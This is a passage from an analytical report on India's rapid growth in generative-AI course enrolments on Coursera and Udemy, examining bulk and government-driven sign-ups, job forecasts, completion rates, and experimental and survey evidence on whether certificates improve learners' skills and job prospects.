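Organisations can add enrolments in large batches. If an engineering college bought access for 2,000 first-year students and put Google AI Essentials on the timetable, it could generate 10,000 enrolments in a term, because the programme now consists of five short courses. India as a whole records that many enrolments in 14 hours.

Many organisations buy access to Coursera in bulk. Its partners in India include the conglomerate Reliance, the state governments of Kerala and Odisha, and several universities, according to Rediff. Gupta says the engineering company L&T trains its staff using Coursera's GenAI library, along with material that L&T has adapted to its own projects. Worldwide, almost 7,000 organisations give people access to Coursera, according to FE News, and those people's GenAI enrolments grew by 234 per cent, faster than GenAI enrolments among all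 learners. Bulk customers are therefore a plausible source of some of India's increase.

It is unclear how many of India's enrolments come through organisations. The gender figures are weak evidence that most do not. In 2025, women made up 42 per cent of GenAI enrolments among learners with access through an organisation, against 36 per cent among all learners. If organisations supplied most of India's enrolments, women's share there might be expected to be nearer 42 per cent than the actual 32 per cent. But Indian companies and engineering colleges may have more men to enrol.

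### Government programmes

The Indian government runs several AI courses. The best known is YUVA AI for All, which the IT ministry launched in 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme for AI. It is a free, four-and-a-half-hour introduction, according to Hindustan Times' *Free AI course by Government of India*. The Press Information Bureau (2026) said the course would be available in 11 Indian languages. Learners can take it on FutureSkills Prime, a training site for technology skills, on iGOT Karmayogi, which trains civil servants, and on Coursera.

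The ministry wants to reach ten million citizens. In January 2026, it expected its national AI literacy programme to draw a million learners within a year. The course had about 130,000 enrolments by the spring, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*.

Other programmes are similar in size. FutureSkills Prime had enrolled or trained 320,000 people in AI and big data by December 2025, Lokmat Times reported. Another 230,000 (2.3 lakh) had joined four courses under the Skilling for AI Readiness (SOAR) scheme, according to TelecomLive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt’s AI courses certified*. The National AI Skilling Initiative, which began in March 2026, had 60,253 participants by August, according to Asianet Newsable's *National AI Skilling Initiative sees 60,253 enrolments in Phase I*. States also have schemes. In Uttar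 Pradesh, 50,000 students took a test on the state's AI course, according to Hindustan Times' *Uttar Pradesh govt's ‘AI for All’ course sees 50,000 students* (2026).

The last column of the table shows how long Indians take to make the same number of GenAI enrolments on Coursera and Udemy, at a rate of 12 a minute.

| Programme | People | Equivalent on Coursera and Udemy |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSkills Prime, AI and big data | 320,000 | 19 days |
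| SOAR | 230,000 | 13 days |
| YUVA AI for All | 130,000 | 8 days |
| National AI Skilling Initiative | 60,253 | 3 days |
| Uttar Pradesh's AI for All | 50,000 | 3 days |

Together these come to about a month and a half of enrolments, and some people may appear in more than one row. Most of these people probably signed up on government sites, which Coursera doesn't count. The National AI Skilling Initiative may be a partial exception, because two of its four modules, AI Essentials and Prompting Essentials, share their names with Google courses on Coursera, but it began at the very end of the period the 2026 report covers.

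Karmayogi could be a larger source of enrolments, since India has millions of public employees and their managers can tell them to take a course. Sangani reported that Coursera was working on the programme. But if civil servants take Coursera's courses on iGOT Karmayogi rather than on Coursera itself, those enrolments don't count towards the 12 a minute.

Official campaigns might still raise Coursera's enrolments indirectly, by persuading people that they ought to know about AI. That effect would be very hard to separate from the effect of everything else Indians hear about AI.

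### Enrolments that learners did not choose

An employer, university or government department can require people to enrol, whereas a price cut, a dubbed course or worry about work can only encourage them. A compulsory sign-up counts the same as a voluntary one, but it reflects what the organisation wants and may show nothing about the learner's interest.

Some AI training in India is compulsory. The Smile Foundation, a charity that trains young people for work, has made AI lessons mandatory for more than 15,000 of them a year, according to Pratahkal's *स्माइल फाउंडेशन का बड़ा फैसला* (2026). The government has also invited schools, colleges and employers to include YUVA AI for All in their teaching, and students whose colleges do so may have little choice about taking it.

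People who get access to Coursera through an organisation are not always required to take a course. An L&T engineer might use the GenAI library out of curiosity or because a manager has set a deadline. Coursera could separate the two cases by publishing how many enrolments were in courses that organisations assigned.

### Worry about jobs

The evidence that worry drives enrolment is circumstantial. New graduates, who have the most to gain from adding a certificate to their CV, make up most of India's GenAI learners. They also have some reason to think certificates count, since 30 per cent of Indian employers are dropping degree requirements, against 19 per cent worldwide, according to World Economic Forum figures in Education21. Worry would also affect AI courses more than others, so it could explain why India leads in GenAI in particular.

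Hope of higher pay would produce the same enrolment pattern as fear of AI. Free Press Journal reported that most of the Indian employers in Coursera's survey said they would pay over 15 per cent more to someone with a GenAI micro-credential, and a graduate who believes them might enrol without being afraid of AI. Enrolment records can't distinguish the two motives, so the obvious way to find out is to ask learners why they enrolled.

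### The EY and Bain forecasts

Coursera's report cites two forecasts, and Business Standard repeated both. EY forecasts that GenAI could transform 38 million jobs by 2030, and Bain forecasts a shortfall of one million AI workers in 2027.

EY's figure of 38 million comes from a study it published in January 2025. The firm broke jobs in different industries into more than 10,000 tasks and judged what GenAI could do with each one. It concluded that AI could fully automate about 24 per cent of the tasks and help people with another 42 per cent. As a result, jobs would change for 38 million workers in the organised sector (roughly, those with registered employers), or about one in 15 of all Indian workers.

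"Transformed" covers very different outcomes. It applies to the job of an insurance clerk who used to write letters and now corrects an AI system's drafts, and to the job of a clerk whose employer no longer needs most of their work. Business Today rightly pointed out that the forecast does not imply 38 million job losses. It doesn't rule out large losses either, because it measures how much work AI could affect, not how employers will respond.

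Gupta cites a later report by EY and the Confederation of Indian Industry in which 47 per cent of Indian enterprises had several uses of GenAI in operation. This is consistent with EY's forecast, but a company can put a chatbot on its website without changing many jobs. To check the forecast in 2030, someone would need to decide how much a job must change to count.

In March 2025, Bain projected that India would have more than 2.3 million AI job openings by 2027 and about 1.2 million people able to fill them, a shortfall of about 1.1 million. That shortfall is sensitive to small errors in either projection. If demand turned out 10 per cent lower and supply 10 per cent higher, it would drop to about 750,000.

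Coursera's 2025 publicity, which Education21 carried, had already cited a similar number, an estimate that India would need one million AI professionals by 2026. That estimate includes the professionals India already has, so it is different from a shortage of one million.

In the EY and industry confederation report, 59 per cent of organisations called the lack of skilled AI workers a major barrier. This supports Bain's forecast of a shortage, but not its estimate of how large the shortage will be. Some companies may also report a shortage when they can't find skilled people at the salary they want to pay.

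Most of India's GenAI learners are taking an introductory course, while the openings Bain counts are for people who can do AI jobs. India's 6.3 million GenAI enrolments a year therefore won't necessarily fill the gap, even though they exceed it several times over. A sales manager who learns to write better prompts, for example, may become more productive without reducing the shortage of machine-learning engineers.

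### Hiring in 2026

Business Today has reported that banking jobs in India rose 52 per cent while software jobs fell 12 per cent. The fall suggests that new AI skills may not lead straight to a software career, but AI specialists could still be in short supply. An outsourcing firm might hire fewer junior programmers and testers while struggling to find people who can build and secure AI systems.

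AI may also have little to do with the fall, because Indian software firms depend heavily on foreign clients and hire less when those clients cut their budgets. Counts of vacancies by occupation and experience would help to separate the two causes. If AI were the main cause, junior coding and testing jobs should have fallen much more than senior ones, and the new graduates who fill India's GenAI courses would be most affected.

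## Whether enrolments lead to skills and jobs

Most GenAI enrolments in India probably end without a finished course. For people who do finish one, displaying the certificate may slightly improve their chances of getting a new job. The best evidence is a randomised experiment with more than 800,000 Coursera learners. Among those whose careers the researchers could follow, reminders to add certificates to LinkedIn raised the share who reported a new job by one percentage point. The experiment included only people who had already finished a course, so it doesn't show whether taking one helped.

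An enrolment can affect someone's working life only if they open the course, finish it, learn something, and then find a job or do their job better as a result. The evidence for each of these steps is weaker than for the one before.

### Starting and finishing a course

The most detailed completion figures are old and come from edX, a rival of Coursera. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019), in *The MOOC Pivot*, analysed 12.67 million registrations for Harvard and MIT courses up to May 2018. They found that 52 per cent of people who registered for a course never opened it. In 2017–18, only 3.1 per cent of those who did open one passed, or about 1.8 per cent of all registrations.

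Completion rates were much higher among people with more at stake, at 15 per cent for those who said they intended to complete the course and 46 per cent for those who had paid for the chance to earn a certificate. Years of research on course design had not raised the overall rate, which was 5 per cent of those who opened a course in 2013–14.

A low completion rate can make a course look worse than it is, because some people never mean to finish. Someone who joins a GenAI course to watch one video about prompts may leave satisfied. Reich (2014) compared survey answers with course records for nine Harvard courses and found that 22 per cent of people who intended to complete a course earned a certificate, against 6 per cent of those who only intended to browse. Most people who intended to finish still did not earn one.

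Learners in poorer countries earned certificates less often. In countries that the United Nations classed as having medium human development, a group that then included India, 0.7 per cent of edX enrolments in 2017–18 led to a paid certificate. The figure for the most developed countries was 1.5 per cent. The cost of a certificate probably explains some of the gap.

Newer evidence from Coursera also suggests that many learners drop out early. The University of London audited 16 of its most popular courses on the platform, and *Evidence-led course design* (Vladimirova, 2026) reports that up to 48.3 per cent of learners in some business courses dropped out before making meaningful progress. The university attributed this to dense material, confusing navigation and too little help at the start. Completion rates improved after it added clearer introductions and early exercises with Coursera's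 AI tutor.

A count of certificates allows a rough estimate of the share of enrolments across Coursera that end in one. Athey and Palikot (2024), in *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market*, recruited every Coursera learner who earned a certificate in business, computing or data science between September 2022 and March 2023 and who came from a developing country or had no college degree. There were 130,000 to 160,000 of these learners a month, equal to about 3 per cent of the roughly 4.5 million monthly enrolments Coursera recorded in 2025. The true share was probably higher, because the count leaves out other subjects and college graduates in rich countries, and Coursera presumably had fewer enrolments in 2022–23.

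The closest Indian comparison is SOAR, the government's free programme of online AI courses. By March 2026, about 29,800 of its 230,000 learners (13 per cent) had earned a certificate, according to TelecomLive. Officials said 5 to 15 per cent was normal for free online courses. *AI joins India's Skills Mission* (Narayan, 2026) reported that by August more than 517,000 people had enrolled and over 100,000 had certificates, which is at least 19 per cent. Earlier learners had had more time to finish by then, and the programme had grown from four courses to 50 qualifications, some of which may be easier to complete.

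SOAR's learners may differ a good deal from Coursera's. More than 190,000 of them were students, according to KNN India's *AI Skilling Gains Momentum As SOAR Enrolment Crosses 1.9 Lakh Mark* (2026). Working adults often can't set aside time for a course the way a teacher can during lessons.

Completion rates have been much lower on SWAYAM, the government portal whose courses can count towards a degree. A parliamentary committee found that under 4 per cent of SWAYAM students had completed their courses since 2017, according to ThePrint's *Less than 4 pc students completed SWAYAM courses since 2017*. Many SWAYAM courses last a semester, so they take far more persistence than a ten-hour introduction to GenAI.

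Completion is harder to estimate for learners whose employer or university pays for their access. They haven't spent their own money, but a manager or lecturer may check whether they finish, and supervision can make a large difference. In PMKVY, India's main government-funded scheme for short-term job training, about 70 per cent of 2.7 million people earned a certificate over three years, according to Careers360. PMKVY relies on training centres and instructors, so an employee with Coursera access and no deadline is unlikely to do as well. The 70 per cent figure may also overstate completion, because the underlying table counts people "trained", which could leave out some who dropped out early.

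Coursera reported in March 2026 that women finish GenAI courses more often than men in "a meaningful minority of countries". If India is one of them, women's share of the people who finish is higher than their roughly 32 per cent share of GenAI enrolments.

### Completion rates applied to India

The table shows how many of India's roughly 6.3 million GenAI enrolments a year would end in a finished course at different completion rates. The figures are illustrative because none of the rates comes from Indian GenAI learners on Coursera or Udemy.

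| Source of the rate | Completion rate | Finished courses out of 6.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, all registrations, 2017–18 | 1.8% | 113,000 |
| SWAYAM since 2017 (upper limit) | 4% | 252,000 |
| SOAR, March 2026 | 13% | 819,000 |
| SOAR, August 2026 | 19% | 1.2 million |
| Harvard and MIT, paying learners, 2017–18 | 46% | 2.9 million |

The top rate is almost certainly too high for India, where many learners take free introductions. It may be too high even for paying subscribers. People on edX paid for a particular course, but Coursera Plus subscribers pay the same monthly fee however many courses they start, so they lose no money by abandoning some of them.

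A small group of committed learners could account for most of the finished courses. If a tenth of the enrolments had a 46 per cent completion rate and the rest had SWAYAM's 4 per cent, the overall rate would be 8.2 per cent, or about 517,000 finished courses. More than half of those would come from the committed tenth. The number of people who finished a course would be lower than 517,000, because some would finish more than one.

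The number of finished courses also may not have doubled with enrolments. If 15 per cent of enrolments led to a finished course when there were 3.2 million a year, but only 7.6 per cent did after enrolments doubled, the number of finished courses would have stayed at about 480,000 a year. A fall that steep is unlikely in one year, but a boom tends to attract more casual learners.

### What a finished course says about learning

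Coursera's evidence on learning comes mostly from quizzes. It says that people who use its AI tutor, Coach, are 9.5 per cent more likely to pass a quiz at the first attempt and complete 11.6 per cent more items per hour. But keener students may be more likely to use the tutor, and passing a quiz straight after a video is easier than remembering the material three months later.

Learners' opinions of a course are a weaker guide, because people can enjoy an exercise without learning much from it. In the University of London's feedback, 79 per cent rated the exercises with Coach "very useful", but only 42.5 per cent said the exercises had challenged them to think in new ways.

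GenAI has also made quizzes less reliable, since a learner can paste the questions into a chatbot and copy its answers. Coursera sells tools meant to discourage this. A practical task would be a better test. For example, a course on checking AI output could give learners a chatbot's report summary that contains four errors and count how many they find.

### The experiment on displaying certificates

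Athey and Palikot's experiment is the best evidence on whether Coursera certificates help people find work. It covered about 880,000 learners, roughly 90 per cent of them from developing countries. The researchers focused on people from developing countries or without degrees partly because of an earlier pilot by Coursera, according to the trial registration, *The value of online credentials in the labor market* (Agrawal, Athey and Palikot, 2022). More than 80 per cent of the certificates were for single courses, and only about 1 per cent were Professional Certificates.

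The researchers randomly assigned half the learners to see a message on their next visit to Coursera. It encouraged them to add their new certificate to LinkedIn, which they could now do in two clicks. Those who ignored the message got one reminder. The other half got neither the messages nor the shortcut, and had to copy a link by hand to display the certificate.

In September 2023, eight to 12 months after the random assignment, Athey and Palikot collected the LinkedIn profiles of about 40,000 learners who had given Coursera their profile address. The main analysis used 36,946 of them.

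| Outcome | Without the prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate on LinkedIn profile | about 17% | +2.8 points |
| New job | 17.3% | +1.0 point |
| New job in technology or management | 12.7% | +1.2 points |

For every 1,000 learners who got the prompt, about 28 more displayed a certificate and ten more reported a new job. In relative terms, new jobs rose by 6 per cent and jobs related to the certificates by 9 per cent. The estimates are fairly imprecise, and the true effect on new jobs could be from about 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. This imprecision may be why the effect on related jobs looks larger than the effect on all new jobs, which include them.

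Nearly all the benefit seems to have gone to learners with poor job prospects. Athey and Palikot used learners' education and work history to predict how likely each was to find a job without the prompt, then divided the learners into thirds by that likelihood. In the bottom third, the prompt raised the share with a new job by 1.3 percentage points, from 11 per cent. In the top third, where 32 per cent found a job without the prompt, the estimated increase was 0.4 points and could easily have been zero.

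A "new job" here could be a promotion at the same company, and it had to appear on the learner's LinkedIn profile. So the prompt might have led people to update their profiles rather than helped them find work. Athey and Palikot tested this by counting only jobs that began at least four months after random assignment, and found a relative effect of about the same size, though less certain. Excluding certificates and new jobs, the two groups' profiles were also almost equally long, at 1,362 and 1,356 characters.

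For the full group, the researchers could see only whether another LinkedIn user had viewed a learner's certificate. The prompt raised the share of learners who got such a view by 0.2 percentage points, from 12.3 per cent. The increase is very small, but with more than 765,000 learners in the analysis, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Athey and Palikot also estimated how much sharing a certificate helped the people who shared one only because of the prompt. The estimate is the gain in jobs divided by the gain in sharing, so a small error in either can change it a lot. In the 2024 version, they estimated that sharing raised the chance of a new job by 24 percentage points, with a plausible range from about zero to 50. In a revision dated November 2025, their estimate was 11 points. Both times, they assumed that the prompt affected people's jobs only by getting them to share.

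The main result is that learners who got the prompt were 6 per cent more likely to report a new job than those who didn't. Coursera's *New Stanford study* wrongly describes this as the difference between learners who shared a certificate and those who did not. Most people in both groups never put the certificate on their profile. A direct comparison of sharers and non-sharers would be much less convincing, because people who share their certificates may also be looking harder for work.

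### Why the experiment does not test the courses

All the learners in the experiment had completed a course, so both groups had gained any skills the courses taught, and comparing them can't show whether those skills were valuable. A certificate could have impressed employers even if the course taught nothing. To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to offer places to some applicants at random, then follow both those who were offered a place and those who weren't.

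The experiment also doesn't show that certificates increase the total number of jobs. If a company in Bengaluru has one vacancy and chooses Priya over Rahul because of her certificate, she gets the job he would have had. That can still be fairer if Priya was the better candidate and had no other way to prove it, but a certificate does less to distinguish candidates when millions of people display it.

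The learners earned certificates in subjects such as Python programming, spreadsheets and project management in late 2022 and early 2023, when GenAI courses were very new. Employers may value an AI certificate more than these because AI skills are scarcer, or less because many introductory AI courses take only a few hours.

The 2025 revision includes a test of how certificates affect the impression a résumé makes. Adding them raised scores by an average of 8.5 points out of 100. Weak résumés gained 15 to 20 points and strong ones almost nothing, which fits the pattern in the job results. An Indian engineer with a good degree and five years' experience would probably gain little from a GenAI certificate.

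Older hiring experiments that Athey and Palikot review had broadly similar results. In one, people recruited online chose between invented job candidates and preferred those with online-course credentials to those with none. In Uganda, certificates for soft skills increased employment and earnings. But when researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers, online degrees helped less than traditional ones. A certificate seems to be better than no evidence of skill, but not a substitute for a conventional qualification.

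American research suggests that the value of certificates varies widely. All4Ed (2026), an education advocacy group, cites a Burning Glass Institute finding that roughly one in three credentials has meaningful value, if value includes moving into a new field or having better long-term prospects. Only about one in nine does if value means short-term pay alone. *The market value of non-degree credentials* (Levy Yeyati, Seyal and Henn, 2025), which analyses 37.7 million American résumés, describes the existing evidence on the value of these credentials as limited.

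### Coursera's survey of learners

Coursera's own figures for India are far more impressive. Among Indian learners, 95 per cent reported a positive career outcome and 55 per cent reported a salary increase, compared with 91 and 46 per cent worldwide. The figures come from a survey of more than 52,000 learners in 179 countries that Coursera (2025) carried out with the polling company Harris.

The survey asked about outcomes after completing a course. If only 13 per cent of enrolments end in completion, the 95 per cent of finishers who reported career benefits would represent about 12 per cent of all enrolments. Free Press Journal reported the 95 per cent figure beside India's 3.6 million GenAI enrolments, so a reader could easily conclude that about 3.4 million of those enrolments had helped someone's career. The survey also covered learners in all subjects, not only GenAI.

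The people who replied may not be typical even of those who finished. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people who completed a course benefited from it. If 140 of them answer the survey, but only 15 of the other 300 do, about 90 per cent of respondents will report a benefit, compared with the 70 per cent of all finishers who benefited. Coursera's announcement gives no response rate, so readers can't judge how serious this problem is.

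The 95 per cent also depends on a broad definition of a career outcome. For the 2023 edition, Coursera counted gaining applicable career skills as a benefit, along with getting a new job or a promotion. By that standard, almost anyone who finished a course and found it useful has benefited. Coursera ran another survey in about 2015, of people who had finished a course at least three months earlier. In that survey, 90 per cent of Indian respondents reported a career benefit, according to Firstpost. But only 36 per cent of those learning for their careers reported a tangible benefit, such as a raise, a promotion or a new job.

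The figure for India was already 89 per cent among career-minded learners in 2017, according to Business Insider India. Because it was that high before GenAI courses existed, the 95 per cent figure for 2025 is very little evidence of the value of learning AI.

Figures for specific career outcomes are more modest. In 2024, Business Standard reported that 21 per cent of Indian learners had found new jobs after completing entry-level Professional Certificates, and that 32 per cent had received a raise. These certificates are long, job-focused programmes, so they should help a career more than a short introduction to GenAI.

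Without a comparison group, even the tangible outcomes are hard to interpret. Many Indian employees get a raise every year whether or not they study, and young graduates change jobs often. If 50 per cent of similar people who took no course also got a raise, the 55 per cent figure for learners would suggest a benefit for one learner in 20. If 55 per cent of them did, the course might have made no difference to pay.

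In the survey, 42 per cent of people worldwide who completed a GenAI course reported a salary increase, compared with 46 per cent of all Coursera learners. GenAI learners may be younger or have finished more recently, which could explain the gap, but the result doesn't support the idea that AI courses bring unusually large rewards.

### Doing the job better

Coursera's evidence about performance at work has the same weaknesses. In its survey, 94 per cent of full-time professionals who had completed a GenAI course reported a positive effect on their work. According to Coursera's *2025 Learner Outcomes Report* (2025), 79 per cent of learners who said their performance had improved saw the improvement within three months of finishing. Both figures are based on learners' judgements of their own work, and someone who writes reports faster with a chatbot may not notice that the reports contain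 more mistakes.

Experiments suggest that teaching people about AI doesn't always make them better at using it. In Puppart and Aru's study, high-school students who read about ChatGPT's limitations were no better at spotting its bad advice. A ten-hour course with practice might well do more than a short text, but it might help with some tasks and not others. A clerk might learn to draft letters quickly and still be unable to tell when the chatbot has misread a contract.

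An employer could test this without much expense. Suppose an engineering company wants to train 400 office staff. It could pick 200 at random to take the course in January and let the others take it in July. In June, managers who don't know who has taken the course would score both groups' speed and accuracy on the same tasks. Everyone would have access to the same AI tools throughout, so any difference would come from the course rather than the software. The company could then compare the benefit with the cost of the staff's time.

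On-the-job training might teach skills that are hard to practise in an online course, but India offers much less of it in AI. Indians make just over 3,000 GenAI enrolments in about four hours, while Narayan reports that a government scheme placed that many apprentices in AI and machine-learning roles in three years.

### Real demand or passing interest

On the optimistic view, the enrolments show real demand and wider access to education. People pay for some of this learning, and the number of paid subscribers to Coursera and Udemy worldwide rose by 44 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to Coursera. In Coursera's learner survey, 70 per cent said the platform gave them learning opportunities they wouldn't otherwise have had. In Athey and Palikot's experiment, the people with the worst job prospects gained most from displaying a certificate.

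Sceptics argue that most enrolments reflect curiosity. Joining a free course takes a few seconds, and about half the people who registered for a course on edX never opened it. Being able to enrol is also different from being able to earn a qualification. Countries with medium human development accounted for 23 per cent of enrolments in Harvard and MIT's online courses in 2017–18, but only 14 per cent of the certificates.

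Enrolling can help some learners find work and do little for others. A new graduate from a little-known college may spend six months earning a certificate that gets her an interview, while five of her classmates join the same course and never finish it. The increase in Indian enrolments is good evidence that more people want to learn about AI, because signing up takes some initiative unless an employer or college requires it. It is much weaker evidence that people are becoming more skilled, and whether it leads to better jobs depends on the small share of learners who complete a course that an employer values.

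People could benefit from a course without finishing it. An accountant who watches two videos and learns never to paste clients' records into a public chatbot has gained something that completion rates don't measure.

### Whether courses can keep up with AI

AI tools change so quickly that parts of a course can be out of date within months. Instructions for finding a feature in a chatbot may fail after the next update, and a prompt-writing trick from 2023 may make no difference to a model released in 2026. Learners who have practised checking a chatbot's claims against the original source can do the same with later ones, so a course that mostly teaches such habits should stay useful longer than one that mostly teaches a single company's product.

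Coursera has responded by making courses faster to produce. Its AI authoring tool, Course Builder, has cut the median time to create a course by 87 per cent, according to an interview in Innovation Leader. This makes old lessons easier to replace, but someone still has to check the new ones. When the University of London used Coursera's AI tools to turn degree material into new courses, it found that academics had to substantially redesign the results, and it rebuilt one series completely.

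Free tutorials and chatbots also compete with courses. A chatbot can explain a new feature on the day it appears, adapt the explanation to a beginner and answer follow-up questions in Hindi or Tamil. For someone who only wants to learn how to use a tool, a chatbot may be more useful than a video recorded a year ago.

Online learning companies reply that assessed credentials provide proof. In the publicity that IT-Online carried, Coursera argued that micro-credentials let people demonstrate skills "verified through assessment" and show employers what candidates can do. Pearson's *Credly issues 50 million digital credentials in under two years* (2026) makes the same case for Pearson's digital badge platform, Credly. A recruiter can click on a badge to see who issued it and what the holder did to earn it. Credly has issued more than six million AI badges in the past 12 months. Badges measure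 achievement better than enrolments do, because people have to meet a requirement to earn one.

This is a good argument for a demanding, well-supervised assessment, but a much weaker one for a certificate that anyone can get by playing the videos or letting a chatbot take the quiz. Udemy's usual certificate is this kind, so for most of its Indian learners the advantage over a free tutorial has to come from the teaching.
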